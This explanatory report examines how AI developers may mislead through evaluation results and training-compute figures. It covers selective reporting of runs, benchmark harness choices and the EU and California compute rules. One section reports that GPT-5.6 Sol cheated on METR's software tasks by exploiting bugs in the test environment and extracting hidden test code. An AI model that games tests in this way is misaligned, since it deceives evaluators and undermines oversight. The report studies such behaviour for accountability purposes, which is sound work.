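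If the developer publishes "2 in 400" from its best run, the report is a half-truth, because the number is accurate but readers will assume it came from the only run or a typical one. Hidden runs also weaken the earlier comparison with the outsider's 14, because z was calculated on the assumption that each tester had reported its only run.

Developers can leave some test runs out of a report without misleading anyone. The International Network advises evaluators to start with small runs to find bugs. It also advises them to adjust prompts and settings on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and use the rest only for the final score. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and record which settings they discarded and why.

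A developer with such records can show that nine missing runs were only trials. Its case is even stronger if it preregistered the test, meaning it settled the method before collecting any data. If the plan also says when to exclude a run, the developer can show that it didn't invent the rule to remove a bad score.

### One model, three time horizons

A test is much harder to score when the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different results from the same data.

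METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, based on estimates of how long each task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, not to how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

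METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same software.

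| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several informative long tasks have no data left |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model gets credit for tasks it did not properly solve |

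METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The confidence intervals cover the uncertainty within one scoring method but not the choice between methods. The interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, well below both other estimates.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under assessment.

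A developer could truthfully publish any of the three horizons if it explained the scoring. A developer trying to show a regulator that its model is below a danger threshold would prefer 11.3 hours, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while one trying to impress investors would prefer 270 hours. If a developer gave each audience the convenient number without explaining the scoring or mentioning the other number, both statements could be half-truths.

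Another tester might also see less cheating. METR believes that the test's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's arrangement with OpenAI shows that the phrase "independently tested" can leave out restrictions on what the tester may publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

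### Four kinds of safety claim

The evidence needed to prove a safety claim false depends on the kind of claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes five types and lists what readers would need to check each one. To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a well-known test, they would need the prompts, the judging method, the scoring rules and the exact model version. Developers typically withhold the prompts and omit the instructions they gave raters.

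For deciding whether a developer misreported, a simpler division into four kinds is more useful:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A number | "The model gave two harmful answers to 400 requests" | The developer's logs, graded by its stated method, give a different count |
| A description of what was done | "Outside experts tested the final model with its filters off" | Access records show that the experts had an earlier version or that the filters were on |
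| A claim of completeness | "These are the results of all our runs" | The logs contain another run |
| A judgement of risk | "We consider the remaining risk low" | Internal messages show that the people responsible thought otherwise, or the claim misstated its basis |

If an outsider counts 14, that does not disprove the developer's statement that it counted two. The strongest evidence about a disputed number is therefore inside the company, and a regulator can settle the question by asking for the 400 transcripts and regrading them.

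Access records and contracts can often disprove a developer's description of what it did. Such a description is false even if the developer believed it, as Anthropic did when it thought its tests had no internet access.

A single unpublished log can disprove a developer's claim that its published logs are complete, but the claim is hard to prove because a missing log leaves no obvious gap. Investigators could look for traces of missing runs elsewhere, such as in records of how much computing power the testing team used. If the developer claims only to have published "all valid runs", it can exclude a run by calling it invalid, and the dispute is then about its reasons for excluding that run.

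A judgement of risk is the hardest kind of claim to disprove. Courts treat it mainly as an opinion, so investigators have to examine whether the developer believed it and what it was based on. Later events prove little, because a serious incident that a developer gave a 1% chance can happen even if the estimate was right.

Developers often combine several kinds of claim in one sentence, such as "we ran all our planned tests on the final model, it stayed below our threshold, and we consider the risk low." Investigators would have to check each claim separately. If the developer had skipped a planned test, the first claim would be false even if the risk was low.

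### Are claims about procedure easier to enforce?

Rules against false claims are easier to enforce when the claims are about procedure, such as what was done or whether an account is complete, than when they are about risk. An authority can check procedural claims against records without having to decide how dangerous a model is, which experts may disagree about. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, investigators could establish whether the company had assigned the tiers without deciding which tiers were right.

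Procedural claims are also fairer to honest developers, because a company can check before publication whether it ran a test on the final model, but it cannot check a forecast of risk in the same way.

The main objection to a law that checks only procedure is that a developer can follow its procedure exactly and still mislead people. It could promise to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, keep that promise with a test that reveals very little, and report the result accurately. Such a law would also give developers a reason to choose tests they expect to pass.

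In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe a case that shows how much the choice of test can hide. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included a test about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI disclosed that it used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. Reed and colleagues don't suggest that OpenAI meant to hide anything.

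The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models. OpenAI reported its results before the recommendation was published, so it could not have followed it, and its numbers and description of the format were accurate. Even so, readers could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

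The objection shows that the law cannot rely on procedural claims alone. Checking those claims will catch a developer that skipped a test or hid a run, but often not one that chose a weak test and described it honestly. One remedy is to set minimum standards for the tests themselves. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes such a standard, which is that signatories' elicitation skills should match those of the people who might realistically misuse the model. But experts may disagree about whether a developer met that standard, so judging compliance involves some of the same uncertainty as judging risk claims.

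Another remedy is to have developers state in advance what would change their minds. Under the code, a developer's report must describe the foreseeable conditions in which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Suppose the developer in the first example had written that it would reconsider if a competent outsider found harmful answers to more than 2% of requests. The outsider found harmful answers to 14 of 400 requests, or 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 5.8%, all above that limit. The developer's original judgement might still have been sincere, but it could not repeat that judgement without addressing the new result.

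### What reporting standards ask for

Standards for reporting evaluations multiplied in 2025 and 2026. They make it clearer which details a developer has left out, but they don't ensure that the test itself is good.

The most specific standard for dangerous abilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Its 28-item checklist asks, among other things:

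- which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards
- how the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities
- who or what graded the answers, and whether anyone checked an automated grader
- how many runs there were and how uncertain the results are
- which results would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether it preregistered them

These items would reveal most of the innocent explanations for 2 and 14. A developer that published only its best result would also have to disclose the other nine or make a false statement when asked how many runs it did. STREAM measures only how well a test is reported, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

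The European code goes further in some respects. Signatories must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how they elicited and scored the model's answers. Omitting one of ten runs could therefore breach the code, and could also make a reply to the Commission incomplete.

Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may show whether a grader's decisions make sense, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If 14 of 400 answers were harmful, a random sample of five would include at least one harmful answer about 16% of the time, compared with about 98% for a random sample of 100. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, which it could do when a result looks suspicious.

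A report that was accurate when published can become outdated. The European Commission's reasons for updating a report include serious incidents, a material change in the model's abilities, and developments that undermine the original tests. If better elicitation methods later show that a test missed a dangerous ability, a signatory may have to revise its report even though the original contained no false statement.

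Other standards are voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A later publication on statistics, announced in NIST's *New Report*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately and confuse different meanings of performance. Some outside evaluators follow their own standards. SecureBio, which assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before its release, uses principles that build on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

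All these standards have to allow some secrecy, since publishing the questions in a weapons test could help an attacker or let future models train on the answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they made and checked a secret set of questions, perhaps with invented examples. If a developer does neither, readers can't check whether it has a good reason for withholding the details.

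### How much system cards disclose

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently recorded whether the report satisfied each item fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then discussed the scores and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

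Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people or by software, so the researchers counted 23. Eight of these were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were satisfied only partly, and seven were not satisfied by any. No report gave an example question, full details of its elicitation methods, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

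Individual tests did worse than this combined score suggests:

| Report | Items at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| o3, laboratory protocols test | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3, long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4, best result for any test | 11 of 23 that applied |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result for any test | 5 of 19 that applied |

The Gemini report also shows how an accurate table can leave out the most useful comparison, in this case with human experts. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's earlier models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

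The study has limits as evidence about the whole industry. The researchers chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, and some developers published too little to assess, so the industry average was probably worse. All three researchers had also helped write STREAM. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so a low score does not mean they broke a promise to follow it.

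Later reviews have found similar gaps. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examined 38 documents, including system cards, papers that introduce benchmarks and reports by outside evaluators. Only 13% disclosed how much effort or computing power went into drawing out the model's abilities (the elicitation budget), and 39% broke down scores by type of question. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also found systematic gaps when it applied a common reporting format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

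Developers do report some of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the European code's elicitation requirements. It noted, for example, that Anthropic had described flexible limits on computing power in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported results for five attempts in some biological tests.

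*Benchmark Contamination* found that system cards disclosed the least of the three kinds of document it examined. It attributes the gaps to the cards' format, because each card covers dozens of tests in limited space, rather than to deliberate withholding. That plausibly explains one missing setting, but it would be less convincing if a developer gave full details for its good results and omitted them for its bad ones.

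The same study shows that people can disagree even about whether a document discloses something. The two coders who classified the documents agreed about the elicitation budget in only 48% of cases, which was not clearly better than chance, partly because they differed on how precisely a document had to identify the testing software. A regulator that wants to punish missing details would therefore have to define those details more precisely than the study did.

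## When does leaving computing power out of a report break a rule?

Developers have no general duty to publish how much computing power they used to train a model. Leaving the figure out breaks a rule only if a law required the developer to report it, or if the developer published part of the total in a way that readers would take for the whole. The figure looks easier to verify than a safety result because it is a sum of operations that the developer's machines carried out, but developers can disagree in good faith about which operations to count.

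### Who has to report compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or the developer learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

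The notification can be due before training starts. Developers reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing power before pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the computing power it uses throughout the model's life.

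A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can reverse a decision to accept the argument if it later learns that the developer's information was substantially incomplete or misleading.

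If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer under the article that also covers misleading answers. The developer's duties then date from when the model passed the threshold, so failing to notify doesn't legally delay them.

California's SB 53, by contrast, does not require a developer to notify anyone that it has crossed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, and transparency reports do not have to include compute. A developer can therefore comply fully without ever publishing how many operations it used. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), reinforcement learning (in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts) or other material modification.

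A developer can still break a rule by miscounting in good faith. Suppose a company with large revenues leaves reinforcement learning out of its count of computing power, wrongly concludes that its model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and therefore publishes no safety framework. It has broken the duty to publish one.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to submit reports, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no general US federal duty to report training compute is known to have replaced it.

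The public has little right to know how much computing power a developer used to train a model. In the EU, most developers must record training compute in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, but they don't have to publish it. Leaving the figure out of a system card breaks neither the EU's rules nor California's.

### How to estimate the total

The usual estimate for a language model is

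C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counted each time the model sees them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

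Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters because it describes dense models, which activate all of them. If a model has 600 billion parameters and activates 100 billion for each token, a developer that used the total would overstate its compute sixfold.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

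6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the EU threshold. If the developer then uses 20% more computing power for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total becomes 1.08 × 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk applies. California's threshold is still more than nine times higher.

The model passes the EU threshold a little over halfway through the later training, but the developer's two weeks began earlier. If the later training was always planned, the two weeks began at the start, because the developer already knew what the total would be. If the developer decided on that training only after seeing the first results, the two weeks began with that decision.

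A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. For example, 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation, would need about 65 days to reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An investigator who found that the chips had worked on the model for 90 days at that rate would calculate 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and could ask what the extra 25 days were for.

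The two methods rarely agree exactly, and the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 9 × 10^24, the true total could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so an honest developer can report a figure below the threshold when the true total is above it. But the margin only covers uncertainty. A developer that has recorded a total of 1.08 × 10^25 cannot report 9 × 10^24 merely because the two figures are less than 30% apart.

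### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader rule that counts all compute the developer used on the project before the final system existed, except resources that were already freely available and work done only to reduce risks to society.

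Under their other principles, developers could use reasonable estimates, but would have to itemise and justify them in an account that others can audit. Duties would apply above either a compute threshold or a cost threshold, because a developer can trade one for the other, for instance by paying people to write training data instead of generating it by computer. Regulators would update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

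| Item | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risk |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if it already existed and was free |
| Experiments whose results the developer discards | Do not count if people only learned from them | Discarded branches count; general research is a grey area |
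| Training a "teacher" model | Does not count | Counts |
| Merged models | Compute behind all the combined weights counts | Counts, except for existing open models |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Does not count if it only reduces risk |

SB 53 settles only the first row. It does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or merging, so a California court might have to decide which of these are part of training.

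**Synthetic data** is training material that a model has generated. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. A developer that counted only the compute for the ten would be ignoring this rule.

**Training on another model's outputs**, known as distillation, causes the widest disagreement. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it for internal use. It then trains a smaller model, with 50 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The large model, which has 200 billion active parameters, generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so the generated tokens add 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

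Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If the teacher's training counted too, as Casper and colleagues recommend, the total would be 5.4 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold. If the company generated ten times as much text and discarded nine tenths of it, the total under the Commission's method would be 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

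Casper and colleagues call the exclusion of teacher models the "distillation loophole". They understood the Commission's draft guidelines to count these models, but the final version of July 2025 leaves them out. The exclusion makes sense when someone else owns the teacher, because the developer may have no way of knowing how much compute went into it. It is harder to justify when the developer trained the teacher itself and has the records.

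Even then, the company might not avoid the stricter duties. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds downstream of its large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation when explaining why models are hard to tell apart. It might therefore argue that the small model is a later stage of the large one. That argument is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of teacher models' compute, and a court could accept either reading. The Commission could also designate the small model as subject to the stricter duties because of what it can do.

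**Merged models** combine the weights of several others. Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes three copies of its 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, trains each with another 4 × 10^23 FLOP and averages their weights. It should count the shared base once and add all three rounds of further training, for a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If it adds only one copy's training, it gets 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly places the merged model below the threshold.

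It is less clear whether developers must report **discarded runs**. A training run might fail at 60% and restart from a copy saved at 50%. The computation between those two points did not contribute to the finished model, so a developer could reasonably leave it out under the Commission's rule. Casper and colleagues would include discarded branches, because a developer could otherwise understate a project's computing power by labelling parts of it as failures.

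Neither approach is stricter on every point. Training a model to refuse requests for help with crimes updates its parameters, so the Commission counts the computing power used. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that developers have no reason to skimp on safety. Their exemption depends on showing that the training did not also make the model more capable, which is often difficult.

Responsibility can also depend on who did the work. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An independent firm that did the extra 20% of training in the earlier example would fall below that threshold. But if the original developer hired a contractor to do that training, it could not leave the compute out of its report, because the guidelines attribute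 work done on a provider's behalf to the provider.

### Honest disagreement or evasion?

Some differences are to be expected when careful people use an imperfect method. Two engineers may estimate average utilisation at 35% and 45%, which changes the hardware estimate by more than a quarter. They may also disagree about how to treat a failed stretch of a training run, or whether a dataset that mixes public and private synthetic text is "publicly accessible".

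Other omissions contradict the wording of the rules. A developer can't plausibly claim that California's total excludes fine-tuning, since the statute explicitly includes it. The EU guidelines require developers to count all operations equally, so a developer can't count some as less than one because its chips performed them at lower numerical precision, a common way to speed up training. A company also has no innocent explanation for reporting 9 × 10^24 operations to a regulator and 3 × 10^25 to investors for the same model, on the same date and by the same method.

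The developer's working papers would usually reveal more than the total. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, including the estimation method and the uncertainty. If a company chose its method before it knew the result and used it for all its models, it is more likely to have excluded computing power in good faith. A company that switched methods when a model approached 10^25 would have to explain the timing, particularly if its staff had discussed the duties it would avoid in internal messages.

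The EU can fine a developer for an honest mistake in counting computing power if the developer was careless, but it probably wouldn't fine one for a careful estimate that later proves slightly low.

Under the EU system, the developers whose accounting most needs checking are the least likely to submit it. A developer that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has to explain its method to the Commission. One that excludes enough items to reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, so the Commission may never see the exclusions unless it asks.

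### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders use the same two methods with poorer information. If a developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens, anyone can calculate 6ND. Otherwise, researchers may work from reports of how many chips a data centre holds and how long training took, or compare the model's performance with that of models whose compute is known.

The research institute Epoch AI, which maintains a large public database of such estimates, considers its best ones accurate to within a factor of about three, and weaker ones to within a factor of ten or even 30. With an error factor of three, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 covers a range from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. Such an estimate might justify a question from the Commission, but it could not prove that a developer had failed to notify.

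Outsiders disagree about whether any model has reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts that threshold several orders of magnitude above current models, but Epoch AI had estimated by June 2025 that training xAI's Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's estimate is more credible because it fits what is publicly known about the size of xAI's data centre. Several companies have also published safety frameworks that SB 53 would not require if their models were far below the threshold.

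Cloud companies could provide better evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much compute each customer uses. The customer's total sets an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer ran. A customer that rented 2,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each for 30 days cannot have used more than 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so that rental alone could not have taken a model past the EU threshold.

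The method is better at ruling out violations than at proving them. A customer with a limit of 8 × 10^25 operations might have trained one large model, trained 20 small ones or mostly answered users' questions. A developer could also divide a project among several cloud companies or use its own data centre. Other proposals would have chips record their work, or let inspectors rerun parts of a training log. All of these would have to produce reliable evidence without exposing the developer's trade secrets.

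### OpenAI's o3 and the cost of thinking longer

The threshold rules in the EU and California cover only training compute, so a developer that omits inference compute from a benchmark result does not break them. The omission can still mislead people who compare the developer's model with others.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions. Most rivals scored around 2%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested it in April 2025.

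The difference does not show that OpenAI's number was false. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs, and suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more compute per problem or a different set of questions. OpenAI had announced two o3 scores, one no higher than 10% and the other above 25%, and Epoch's result is close to the lower one.

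OpenAI later confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December. The released model was adapted for chat and other products and could not use as much inference compute as the preview, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks. On the first of these benchmarks, the preview had scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize did not rank it at the high setting because it failed to answer most of the tasks.

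These figures don't isolate the effect of compute. The gap between 76% and 88% is the cleanest comparison, because both scores come from the same preview model, run with different amounts of compute. The drop to 53% also reflects a change of model, and the preview had been trained on 75% of the benchmark's public dataset.

Another undisclosed condition of the FrontierMath result was OpenAI's involvement in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this involvement became public only with the record score, and that Epoch accepted it should have been more open. Readers comparing o3 with rivals had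 reason to want to know about OpenAI's access to the answers, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on them.

For a fair comparison in December 2024, OpenAI needed to state how much compute each score required, what software surrounded the model, which questions were used and what access OpenAI had to the answers. In April 2025, it also needed to make clear that customers were getting a different model from the one tested. If a company used an old score to sell a new product without saying so, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even though the score was real.

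### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Some gaps between scores come from the test software rather than from more compute. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

Such software, called a harness, controls what a model can see, which tools it has and what it remembers between moves. With the standard harness, Astra could remember only what it wrote down. The other harness preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long sessions.

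| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's higher score, 99.9%, cost less at every level of effort. The memory features reduced the number of tokens by 49% across the cases that both harnesses solved, so Astra did not reach that score by using more inference compute. A rule that required OpenAI to disclose only compute would not have revealed the use of memory features, the setting that mattered most.

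The main problem was the comparison with other models. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

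OpenAI had good reason to know how much these two settings mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, showed that they raised Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. In its launch table, OpenAI reported Astra's score with those settings and Sol's without them.

That article also supports OpenAI's defence. Five weeks before Astra's launch, the company had reasonably argued for these settings because they match how customers use its models, so it did not invent them to rescue a bad result. Other developers can use the features too. ARC Prize had measured the 99.9% result itself, and OpenAI disclosed the different harness, though only in a footnote.

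The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the footnote's caveat. If specialist journalists misread the table, many customers probably did too, which matters because the FTC considers whether a claim is likely to mislead. The agency would still have to show that the difference could affect a purchase. That might be hard, because Astra also beat Sol by a wide margin on the standard harness.

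OpenAI could have made the comparison fair by reporting both of Astra's scores and naming the harness beside every score. ARC Prize now plans to publish labeled results from both harnesses.

The score had also changed between drafts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found 98.6% in the version OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo. OpenAI may have switched from the maximum-effort result to the high-effort one. In ARC Prize's table, Astra with OpenAI's memory features scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI's page states that it reports each model's best result at any effort level. Reporting the best result flatters a model slightly, but OpenAI disclosed that it does this.

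Another change did involve inference compute. OpenAI raised Sol's score on a new cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% after first publishing the page. It then told Fortune that it might restore the lower score, because the higher one used a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Either score could be accurate if labeled with the level of reasoning used. Vincent Sunn Chen, a benchmark researcher at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late revisions are common and proposed that developers explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a published score.

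### Why hidden chips lead to criminal cases

Authorities respond far more severely when someone hides where AI chips are going. The United States requires a licence to export many advanced chips to China, and a wilful violation of its export control law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

One reason for the difference is that a licence works only if the government can decide before the chips leave. A developer that notifies the Commission late can still assess its model and hand over the missing documents, but the United States has little chance of recovering chips once they are running in a foreign data centre. The false paperwork also helps prosecutors show intent, because people rarely relabel a shipment by accident.

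American prosecutors also don't have to prove fraud in these cases, because Congress made unlawful exports and smuggling crimes in their own right.

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. On 8 December, the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy H200 chips. The earlier shipments were still illegal, because Hsu had needed permission when he sent them.

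In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors used fraud law against a similar kind of concealment, charging three men with deceiving suppliers of computer servers about who would end up with the equipment. The alleged victims were companies that had sold valuable goods because of a false promise, so the charge resembles ordinary commercial fraud.

Neither case involved a developer's report on a model. To convict a developer that trained on smuggled chips, prosecutors would have to show that it knew about the smuggling scheme or took part in it. But the developer would have a strong motive to understate its hardware, and a false compute report could become evidence in an export case.

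### DeepSeek's $6 million model

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people repeated that figure as the cost of building the model, although DeepSeek had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The company's supply of chips is also disputed.

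The reported numbers are consistent with one another. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, that is roughly a third of an H800's standard peak speed, which is plausible. Outsiders can check the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the weights, but they cannot check the number of tokens or the hours. The calculation therefore shows that the claim is credible but does not verify it.

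Casper and colleagues object that the figure leaves out the training of R1, a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. By their principles, that compute belongs in the total. The omitted training may have cost little, since DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. The excluded research, failed experiments and hardware purchases probably cost far more. R1 was built on V3's base model, so a total for the whole project would have to count the base model's training only once.

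The more serious dispute is over which chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China and could legally export there until October 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, including some H100s, which Nvidia had always needed a US licence to sell to China. In June 2025 an American official alleged that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the export controls. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. No court is known to have decided the matter.

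DeepSeek's cost estimate does not appear to have broken a compute-reporting rule. V3's total computing power was about a third of the EU threshold, and DeepSeek disclosed the main costs that the estimate left out. If investigators proved that DeepSeek had trained V3 on smuggled H100s, its statement about the hardware would be false, and the people who arranged the shipments could face criminal charges.

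## Which penalties and checks deter misreporting?

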